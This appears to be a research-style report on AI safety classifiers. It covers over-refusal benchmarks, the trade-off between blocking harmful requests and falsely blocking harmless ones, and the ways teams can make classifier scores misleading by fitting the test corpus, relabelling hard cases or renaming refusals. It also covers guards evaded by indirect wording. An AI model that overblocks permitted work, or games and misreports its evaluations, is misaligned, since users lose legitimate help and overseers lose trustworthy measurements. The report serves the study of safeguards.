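| 0.05 | 7.5% | 0.02% | 37 |
| 0.01 | 13.2% | 0.005% | 13 |

As each abstention becomes less of a burden on users, the system affects six times as many harmless requests, but the total burden on users falls by more than 90%, and fewer harmful requests get through. A high fallback rate is therefore not enough to show that a filter is too strict, because it could also be the right response to a fallback that burdens users very little.

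This argument assumes that an abstention always prevents the harm. Suppose a share q of the harm remains, because a reviewer misses the request or the weaker model gives useful help. Blocking is then better than abstaining when

p > (C_FB − C_AB) / (C_FB + q × C_FA).

If an abstention is a fifth as bad as a false block and q is zero, the blocking threshold is 80%, as before. If q is 30%, like the miss rate in the image experiment, the classifier should block whenever p is above about 2.7 in a million. It would then refuse 1.3% of harmless requests outright and abstain on another 2.4%. Even a q of 1% lowers the blocking threshold to about 80 in a million. So for the most severe harms, a fallback can replace most refusals only if it is almost perfectly safe.

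The prediction would be wrong if companies replaced refusals with a milder fallback and kept the same trigger rate, even though no cap prevented them from raising it. The best test would compare trigger rates for refusals and fallbacks on the same model. Claude Fable 5, which hands flagged requests to a weaker model on most interfaces, provides less clear evidence because a more capable model may also justify a stricter filter.

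Claude Code provides some evidence against a simple version of the prediction. A false block there usually leads to just one retry, yet Anthropic's second check raises the miss rate by 10.4 percentage points to lower the false-block rate by 8.1 points. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, that trade is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block, but losing a production database would be far worse than 780 retries.

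The likely explanation is that blocks stop being a minor inconvenience when there are many of them. With the first check alone, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to approve actions by hand again. With both checks, which together block 0.4%, it could take about 5,000.

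## Do strict limits on false allows cause overblocking?

If makers tighten the limit on false allows and change nothing else, a classifier will block more harmless requests, and the evidence for this is strong. But the safest systems do not always overblock the most, because systems also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety and overblocking are correlated only in some groups of systems.

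Many relevant studies test whole AI models rather than separate classifiers, so a refusal may come from the model's training, a classifier around it, or both.

### Do safer systems refuse more harmless requests?

*XSTest* (2023), the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, includes 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". The paper attributes such refusals to models' sensitivity to particular words. Within a year the test was too easy for the best models, and Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the safe prompts.

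In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test. They had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into harmless prompts that still sounded alarming, then kept those that a panel of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including a "hard" subset of about 1,000. They also assembled 600 harmful prompts.

Across 32 models, the rank correlation between rejecting harmful prompts and rejecting hard harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The Claude models of the time had the highest rejection rates for both kinds of prompt, while Mistral's models accepted most prompts of both kinds.

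Cui and colleagues' selection of hard prompts probably raised this correlation. They picked harmless prompts that several leading models had already rejected, so the subset concentrates on mistakes that cautious models were known to make. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) also found that refusal rates rise sharply when researchers select harmless prompts close to a model's safety boundary. Even in 2024, newer models typically refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

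Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open models. If safer models always refused more, the correlation would be strongly negative. Four of their models show why it isn't:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
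| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek show the expected trade-off between harmful answers and refusals, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both. The harmful-answer rates are less certain than the refusal rates because the two models that Hasan and Biswas used as judges often labeled the same answer differently.

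A trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal can exist within each developer's models and still disappear when researchers pool them. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot. They sent each model 270 harmful instructions and a harmless rewrite of each one. The correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal was only −0.10 across all 72 models, but it was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models.

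This is probably because one developer's models have fairly similar abilities, so the differences between them mostly reflect how cautious the developer made them. Models from different developers differ enough in ability to hide the effect of caution. The groups of seven are small, and Nakao and Takemoto describe their statistics as exploratory.

Among the 14 classifiers that Harsh and colleagues compared, those that caught a larger share of harmful texts also tended to block a larger share of harmless ones. The rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.73. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which tests models on national security and public safety, found no model that kept both harmful compliance below 15% and refusals of harmless prompts below 2%.

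### Dangerous and harmless biology questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tests models for both false allows and overblocking. Fifteen experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Many of the harmless prompts deliberately come close to dangerous subjects, for example by asking for commonly known facts about bioweapons. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models.

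| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (first run) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and the models with the highest refusal rates on dangerous prompts also had the highest refusal rates on harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results for 13 models. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, slightly fewer than any other model.

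SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded". The most cautious models mostly refused harmless questions bordering on dangerous subjects and seldom refused questions about ordinary biology.

### What happens when makers tighten one system

The clearest causal evidence comes from Harsh and colleagues' study, where counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe instead of safe greatly increased the share of harmful texts the classifier caught. Their figures imply that the change also raised false blocks from about 7% to 46%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the stricter rule must have caused the whole increase.

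The 46% probably overstates what ordinary users would experience. All the harmless texts came from a collection that an automated tool had scored for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted anything scoring up to 0.5 out of 1 as harmless, so some were mildly offensive.

Researchers can also make a model more cautious by "steering" it, which means pushing its activations in a direction associated with refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at medium strength and narrowed at high strength, where the model refused nearly everything.

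Adding a defense to a model has less predictable effects than changing a threshold. Cui and colleagues found that many defenses against jailbreaks greatly increased over-refusal. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in their study. Harmful compliance fell from 90.1% to 84.6% on average, while over-refusal rose in nine models and fell in seven. In one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refusals of harmless instructions rose from 7% to 96%, so a general instruction to be careful can evidently change much more than a model's threshold for refusing.

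Successive versions of a commercial model provide weaker but more realistic evidence. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and then a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen.

| Model | Harmless target refused | Borderline target refused | Dual-use target refused |
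|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and 21 of them had harmless targets. No request went from refused to answered. Almost all the Claude refusals cited safety policy in similar wording, which suggests that a filter around the model produced them.

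Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening did not improve detection of harmful requests. Their test could not have shown an improvement on dual-use requests, because the earlier versions already refused all of them. The test also doesn't include disguised requests, which a stricter filter might have stopped. Some of the dual-use refusals may be mistakes, since those requests describe legitimate research. One is for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which could be useful in a treatment.

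### Does Gemini show that safety can be free?

Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, because Google had introduced refusals at the API level. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can be made safer without becoming less useful.

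However, a fixed trade-off would predict almost the same result. In the earlier model with two bell curves, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results correspond to curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The table shows how an equally skilled system would perform at other thresholds.

| Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 45.5% | 0.4% |
| 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 80.2% | 4.8% |
| 96.4% | 23.7% |

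Going from 45.5% to 73.5% would add only about 2.5 percentage points of false blocks, close to what Marshall and colleagues observed for Gemini. Going from 80.2% to 96.4% would add another 19 points. Grok's first run also falls close to this curve, so Grok may differ from Sonnet mainly in how cautious it is. The comparison is rough because language models don't literally work this way, but it shows why a system that starts from a permissive setting can seem to become much safer without more false blocks. A near-zero limit on false allows also requires the last few percentage points, which add the most false blocks.

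Those last misses may also have little to do with caution. One subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. If a system doesn't recognize a subject as dangerous, its makers would have to lower the threshold a long way to catch those prompts, and would block many harmless requests as a result. Teaching the system about the subject would block far fewer.

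### Better classifiers can reduce both errors

One objection is that the trade-off isn't fixed, since a better classifier can reduce both false allows and false blocks. Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark, which combines about 200 items from each of seven older benchmarks, supports this.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
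| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

Llama and OLMo make opposite mistakes, but comparing Llama with Gemma is more informative. Both miss nearly the same share of harmful items, but Llama flags three times as many harmless ones, so it overblocks mostly because it is worse at telling the two apart. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini flags about as many harmless items as OLMo but misses far fewer harmful ones. Among Harsh and colleagues' classifiers, Nemotron Safety catches 77% of harmful texts and blocks about 31% of harmless ones, while PoliteGuard catches only 59% and blocks about 54%.

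This doesn't contradict the causal claim, which is about tightening the limit at a given level of skill. When a classifier improves, its makers can use the gain to reduce either kind of error. Users benefit from every improvement if the limit stays where it is, but they may see no reduction in false blocks if the makers tighten it each time. The room for improvement can be large. Anthropic's prototype weapons classifier refused 44% of traffic, and a better version refused under 2%.

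Specialized classifiers don't always reduce both overblocking and false allows. The four dedicated safety classifiers in Hu's study each flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, but ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed many harms it wasn't designed to detect.

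Improvements can also be specific to one kind of traffic. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a classifier that considers both a harmless and a harmful reading of each request before deciding. The version trained on the WildGuardMix prompt collection had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, of about 89 on that collection but 69 on ToxicChat. A company could therefore choose a classifier with a high benchmark score and still get a poor trade-off between false allows and overblocking on its own traffic.

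Overblocking doesn't require a strict limit either. Hu's test of Llama-3.1-8B set no near-zero target for false allows. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) asked models whether an agent's proposed action should go ahead. The models stopped 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and approved only 1.0% of those that should have been stopped. These models already leaned heavily towards blocking, although the 28.1% isn't an estimate for ordinary work because many of the scenarios were designed to provoke unnecessary caution.

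### Evidence from content-removal law

None of these experiments varies a company's written error budget. Laws on removing online content offer a closer comparison because they penalize one kind of mistake much more than the other. In the United States, an online service that promptly removes material after a copyright complaint is protected from liability for that material, and it usually risks little if the material was lawful.

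*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work in question, and about 28% raised questions about their validity. Some services said they removed material in doubtful cases because they feared liability. Their accounts support the claim that strict limits cause overblocking, but the percentages describe the requests and don't show how much lawful material the services removed.

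From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Systematic failures could lead to fines of up to €50 million, but the original law set no penalty for removing lawful posts. Critics expected this asymmetry to make networks delete almost anything that users reported.

The networks' own figures don't fit that prediction. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) reports that YouTube removed about 27% of reported items in the first half of 2018, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. These rates don't rule out overblocking, because nobody outside the companies could check how many of the removed posts were lawful. The networks also deleted many posts under their own rules.

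For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024), legal experts assessed comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful. In Sweden, which had nothing like NetzDG's deadlines and fines, the figure was 94.6% on both platforms. The difference is consistent with the law having some effect. But since nearly all the deleted comments were lawful in Sweden too, most of these deletions probably had other causes, such as the platforms' own rules and page administrators' choices.

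The legal evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the causal claim. One-sided liability gives companies a reason to remove too much, but the size of the effect depends on how they check complaints and on what they would have removed anyway.

### Who bears the false blocks

False blocks fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Google's cyberattack probe flagged short harmless security questions almost ten times as often as short ordinary prompts. An average over all traffic can hide this difference. If biologists send 1% of a service's harmless requests, a classifier could block every one of them and still have a false-block rate of 1%.

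Overblocking affects biologists more in some tasks than in others. The four Claude models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein and 84% of requests to design an enzyme, even though those targets were also harmless. Refusals are especially disruptive in automated research, where a refusal at one step can stop the entire process. The most cautious models in Marshall and colleagues' study also refused more conceptual questions than other models, which affects students and teachers as well as laboratories.

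For clinicians, the best evidence comes from Nakao and Takemoto's simulated hospital, where 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. Real hospital staff would probably see lower rates, because every harmless instruction in the simulation was a rewrite of a harmful one.

Some false blocks depend on who a text is about. In Hasan and Biswas's study, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.6% overall. The extra refusals didn't come with better protection, since the model also gave harmful answers to hostile prompts about Jewish people more often (0.19%) than to those about Muslims (0.04%), although both rates are very low. In Hu's benchmark, the same model flagged a harmless sentence in which someone described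 coming out to their parents.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Hu's study doesn't break down results by dialect, so it doesn't show whether newer models have the same problem.

The evidence on other languages is mixed. *TRACE* tested 18 classifiers on English and Chinese prompts, and 17 of them had higher F1 scores in Chinese. Llama Guard 4 was the exception, scoring 69 in English and 57 in Chinese. F1 scores don't separate false blocks from false allows, so a classifier with a higher score in Chinese could still produce more false blocks in Chinese than in English. Chinese is also one of the best-represented languages in AI training data, so these results are weak evidence about languages with much less text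 available.

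## Can a classifier meet the target by fitting the test corpus?

Yes, and doing so can make the classifier less safe. Suppose a team tests the weaker classifier from the earlier examples, with harmful scores centered on 3, on 100 harmful requests. To miss none of them, the classifier typically has to block about 31% of harmless requests. The team then writes nine rules, each of which blocks only the exact text of one of the nine lowest-scoring harmful requests. The team can then raise the threshold to just below the tenth-lowest score, which cuts false blocks to about 4.5%. On this corpus, the classifier now meets a budget of zero false allows and at most 5% false blocks. But about 10% of new harmful requests would get through, compared with about 1% before the team wrote the rules.

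Deleting the nine requests from the corpus would have the same effect. A large classifier can also memorize test cases during training, without anyone writing a rule.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. The 100 requests were a fair sample of harmful requests until the team used them to decide what to fix.

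### Routes to a misleading score

The table gives an invented example of each route.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Training on the test cases or patching them | The makers add a rule for each attack the classifier missed. Slightly different attacks still get through. |
| Keying on surface words | The classifier catches every test case that mentions a bomb, but misses the same requests in vaguer language. |
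| Removing or relabelling hard cases | A classifier misses 3 of 100 harmful requests. The team decides those 3 were harmless and reports no misses. |
| Narrowing what counts as harmful | A new policy covers only complete instructions, so partial ones no longer count as false allows. |
| Changing the denominator | A filter misses 1% of harmful requests. If each attacker sends 50, about 40% of attackers get an answer, but the company reports only the 1%. |
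| Renaming blocks as fallbacks | A service that refused 4% of harmless requests sends most of them to a weaker model. It reports 0.5% refusals, although the classifier stops as many as before. |
| Crediting the filter with the model's refusals | The filter blocks 30 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses another 65. The company says its filter is 95% effective. |

Some of these changes can be improvements, since labels are sometimes wrong and users usually prefer a fallback to a refusal. The score becomes misleading when a team presents such a change as an improvement in the classifier's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

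### Classifiers that recognize the test

Each test collection has its own format and topics, and a classifier can learn these instead of what makes a request harmful. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to detect attacks, using 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from.

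Fomin measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. With the usual method, which trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probe on that dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the probe ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. The AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points for all four language models in the main tests.

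The datasets' official test sets gave an AUC of 0.997, so keeping test cases out of training is not enough if the training data comes from the same sources. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared how ten guard models (language models that act as safety classifiers) performed on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a professional context, such as a research project or a security audit.

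| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that allows nearly everything scores much higher on the public set. If we count only harmful prompts, Young's figures imply that ShieldGemma's gap shrinks from 28 points to 9 at most. But the mix doesn't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only 29–36% of the harmful new ones.

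Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove Qwen3Guard's developers trained on the public prompts. The new prompts are also less blunt, which can cause a large drop by itself. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) had a language model rewrite 647 harmful requests so that each had blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same aim. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, while Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%. To measure the effect of novelty alone, researchers would need new prompts that are as blunt as the old ones.

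*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector called protectai-v2, which had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorization. However, the detector may have failed because the second set tested a different task. Its makers designed it to detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, while the second set is about harmful requests.

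Even without new styles of attack, a guard's score on one subject is a poor predictor of its score on another. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples generated from more than 150 real policy documents. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but less than 4% of those based on European data protection law.

### Surface words and phrasing

Classifiers that rely on particular words both miss attacks and flag harmless content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for IBM's Granite guard on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. The guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined models trained to resist prompt injection. They missed 73–86% of attacks that avoided the familiar cues and wrongly flagged 25–71%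 of harmless content.

Classifiers often learn these shortcuts from their training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that responses containing refusal language are almost always labeled "harmless" in two widely used training sets, so classifiers learn to treat that language as a sign of safety.

When one person writes both the classifier and the test, the two can easily share a vocabulary. *ILION* (Chitan, 2026) describes a filter for agents' actions that relies on hand-picked word lists. The filter outscored three established products on 380 test cases that Chitan also wrote. Chitan tuned its thresholds on 20 further cases of the same kind and left the other products at their default settings. The result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle actions that someone else described.

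Training a guard to do well on over-refusal tests can also make it miss more harmful requests. Karne first trained Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and some ordinary harmless ones, then trained another version with 1,350 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench added. The extra prompts cut false blocks on XSTest, a different over-refusal test, from 13.7% to 9.6%. But the first version caught 42% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that the guarded model would answer, and the second caught under 4%. OR-Bench's prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard had learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was safe.

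Karne got much better results by training on both harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. That version caught 89% of the same harmful requests, up from 24% for the original guard, and wrongly flagged only about 1% of indirectly worded harmless ones. It also caught more harmful prompts on outside benchmarks, so the improvement wasn't limited to Karne's own requests. But it flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4% for the original guard.

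### Relabelling cases and redefining harm

Developers often find that their classifier's apparent errors are errors in the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a review of the apparent errors that the company's guard made on public benchmarks. The review found that most of the harmful prompts the guard appeared to miss were mislabeled.

A classifier could plausibly meet the target by fitting the test corpus, because the cases that a good model fails contain an unusually large share of wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows this pattern in image benchmarks. It cites ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that models got wrong. The test's makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

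If reviewers check only the cases where the classifier disagrees with the label, they will miss the cases where both are wrong. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of cases and the labels are independently wrong on 5%. The classifier then appears to be wrong on 14% of cases. If impartial reviewers correct the labels wherever the two disagree, the apparent error rate falls to 9.5%, which is slightly below the true 10% but much closer to it than 14%.

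One-sided relabelling is more of a problem when the reviewers aren't independent of the classifier. *CourtGuard* (2026) reviewed cases that its own system had flagged as violations and the benchmark had not, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. This changed about 14–15% of the labels in two benchmarks, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Requiring unanimity is a strong safeguard, but people who read a persuasive explanation first may be more inclined to accept the verdict. The procedure also turned apparent false blocks into correct ones without an equally thorough search for false allows.

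A team can also improve its score by changing the definition of harm from one test to the next. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English benchmarks for the largest Qwen3Guard model. For each benchmark, the Qwen team counted "controversial" prompts as either safe or unsafe, depending on which scored better. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86, below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard in the same comparison.

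The Qwen team discloses this choice below the results, and there is a reasonable case for it because the benchmarks follow different policies. But a company that deploys the guard has to choose a setting before it sees the correct labels, so 86 is a better estimate than 90 of the score it can expect.

### Changing what a team counts

Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 harmless requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of the 100,000. The false-block rate is 1% per request. If the blocks fall at random, about 63% of users have at least one request blocked. If the blocks are split evenly among 50 biologists, only 5% of users are affected, but each biologist has a fifth of their requests blocked. A company could truthfully report the 1% rate in either case, or report the share of users affected, which depends on who sends the blocked requests.

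Counting whole sessions can make a filter look better at catching attacks because one flag at any point counts as a success. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every ExploitBench attempt, but only after an average of 27 turns.

A team can also lower its miss rate by adding easy harmful requests to the corpus. If a classifier misses 3 of 100 harmful requests and the team adds 900 that it catches, the miss rate falls from 3% to 0.3%. A target of zero prevents this trick, since the three misses remain.

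Relabelling blocks as fallbacks can hide refusals too. Suppose a classifier stops 400 of 10,000 harmless requests, refusing 50 and sending 350 to a weaker model. The classifier's refusal rate is 0.5%. If the weaker model refuses 200 of the 350, users see a refusal rate of 2.5%.

### Who made the refusal?

When a filter guards a model that already refuses many harmful requests, testing the whole system doesn't show how much the filter contributes. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Their filter replaced the model's answer with a fixed message whenever it blocked a request, so they could count the blocks exactly. They used a language model to identify the refusals.

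WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, was tested in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test. The share of all refusals that came from the filter depended on what it read.

| What the filter read | Blocks by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
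| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case, the filter never received the image, so it could not have misjudged the image. In a related test, two text-only filters blocked no requests sent as images, whether harmful or harmless, while a filter that could read images blocked 99 of 100 harmful ones.

The third case can happen only in a test, where the researchers have both the original request and the disguised version and may easily give the filter the original by mistake. A real attacker sends only the disguised version. The attack success rate was 1% when the filter received the original, compared with 25–48% when it received the disguised version.

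The models might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway, so the filter's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran the models without the filter. Adding it reduced successful attacks by 9–20 percentage points when it read the disguised request, and by 38–59 points when it read the original. WildGuard was useful, but the unrealistic test, in which it read the original request, exaggerated its benefit by a factor of three to six.

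Karne's results show that a filter can catch nearly everything and still contribute little. Gemma-4-31B, the model the guards were protecting, answered only 12 of the 647 bluntly worded requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 608 of the 647, but only 6 of those 12. A standard test would therefore count more than 600 catches, although the filter stopped only 6 requests that the model would have answered. With indirect wording, the model answered 340 requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught about 4% of those. The best of the four text guards caught 55%.

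A company can't add the filter's catch rate to the model's refusal rate as if they covered different requests, because the filter may catch requests the model would refuse anyway. Karne argues that these catches add nothing. That goes a little too far, since they are a useful backup if an attacker gets past the model's training or the company switches to a more permissive model.

### Thresholds that stop working after a model update

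A classifier's test score can also become misleading even if nobody changes the classifier or the corpus. A probe reads the guarded model's activations, so an update to the model can shift the probe's scores while the threshold stays the same.

In the example with means 3 apart, a threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 25% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 1, the same threshold blocks 9% of harmless requests and misses 5% of harmful ones. If the update lowers every score by 1, it blocks almost no harmless requests and misses 63% of harmful ones. The AUC is about 98% in all three cases, because neither update changes the order of the scores.

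In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on 16 updates to public language models. They trained a probe on the old version of each model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same probe and threshold on the new version. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in all.

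In the first group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-trained version, the false-block rate at least doubled in eight. The largest change was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the second group, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so it is unclear whether the type of update explains the difference.

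The one large fall in false blocks is more worrying for safety. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false blocks fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. A team that monitored only complaints about false blocks would have thought the classifier had improved. The AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, and it changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons.

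Shire and Kim built these probes themselves and make no claim about any deployed system. A company that rechecks its thresholds after every update would avoid most of the problem.

### Deliberate gaming and honest iteration

A team games its target if it makes a change that it knows will improve the score without improving protection. It can also get a misleading score through a series of reasonable decisions. It finds a missed attack, adds similar examples to the training data, corrects a wrong label and tests again on the same corpus. Each step may improve the classifier a little, but after many rounds the team has chosen its data, labels and threshold partly because they work on those particular cases. Because the team keeps the best-scoring version, the score also partly reflects luck.

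We lack public evidence that developers of safety classifiers deliberately game their tests. Young's results are consistent with training on public prompts, but also with a difference in difficulty. Fomin's probes fitted their datasets through ordinary training. The Qwen team disclosed how it calculated its average, and Astroware reported that it had reviewed the labels.

The best evidence suggests that such errors arise from software design. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference code for one defense stored each prompt in a single field, which couldn't distinguish what an attacker had sent from the request behind it. Anyone who reused the code faithfully could give the defense the wrong text without noticing. They also examined four other testing programs and a benchmark. They found similar weaknesses in how these stored prompts, but they found no published score that the problem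 had inflated.

The lack of evidence doesn't show that gaming is rare. Companies have commercial reasons to report good scores, and outsiders usually can't see the training data or the discarded versions of a classifier. For someone deciding whether to trust a score, the developer's intentions matter less than whether the test cases influenced the classifier.

### When a fixed corpus is useful

The main argument for keeping a fixed corpus is that it catches regressions, where a new version fails at something an older version did well. If the cases and labels stay the same, any change in the score must come from the system, whereas a lower score on new cases could just mean that they are harder.

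Kang and colleagues found that newer guard models in a series often covered more types of risk but did worse on common ones. Llama Guard 2 caught 86% of their unsafe cybersecurity examples, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 70% and Llama Guard 4 caught 76%.

A small corpus can be enough for such comparisons. Hu found that about 100 items were enough to rank content moderators reliably when all of them judged the same items. But Hu's moderators differed widely in accuracy, and a team would need many more cases to tell apart two classifiers that both miss less than 1% of harmful requests. A corpus large enough to compare classifiers can also be too small to certify one. By the rule of three, a classifier that catches all 100 harmful cases in a test could still have a miss rate of up to 3%.

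Patched cases belong in a regression corpus. If a team wrote nine rules to stop nine attacks, it should check after each update that those rules still work. Passing that check shows only that the old fixes still work, so the team shouldn't count it as evidence about new attacks.

Stored harmless prompts also help detect and correct changes in a probe's false-block rate after a model update. Shire and Kim tested a check that estimates the new rate by comparing the probe's scores on these prompts before and after the update. Across many layers of the models in their first group, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-block rate back to about 1% in all nine of the group's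 main comparisons.

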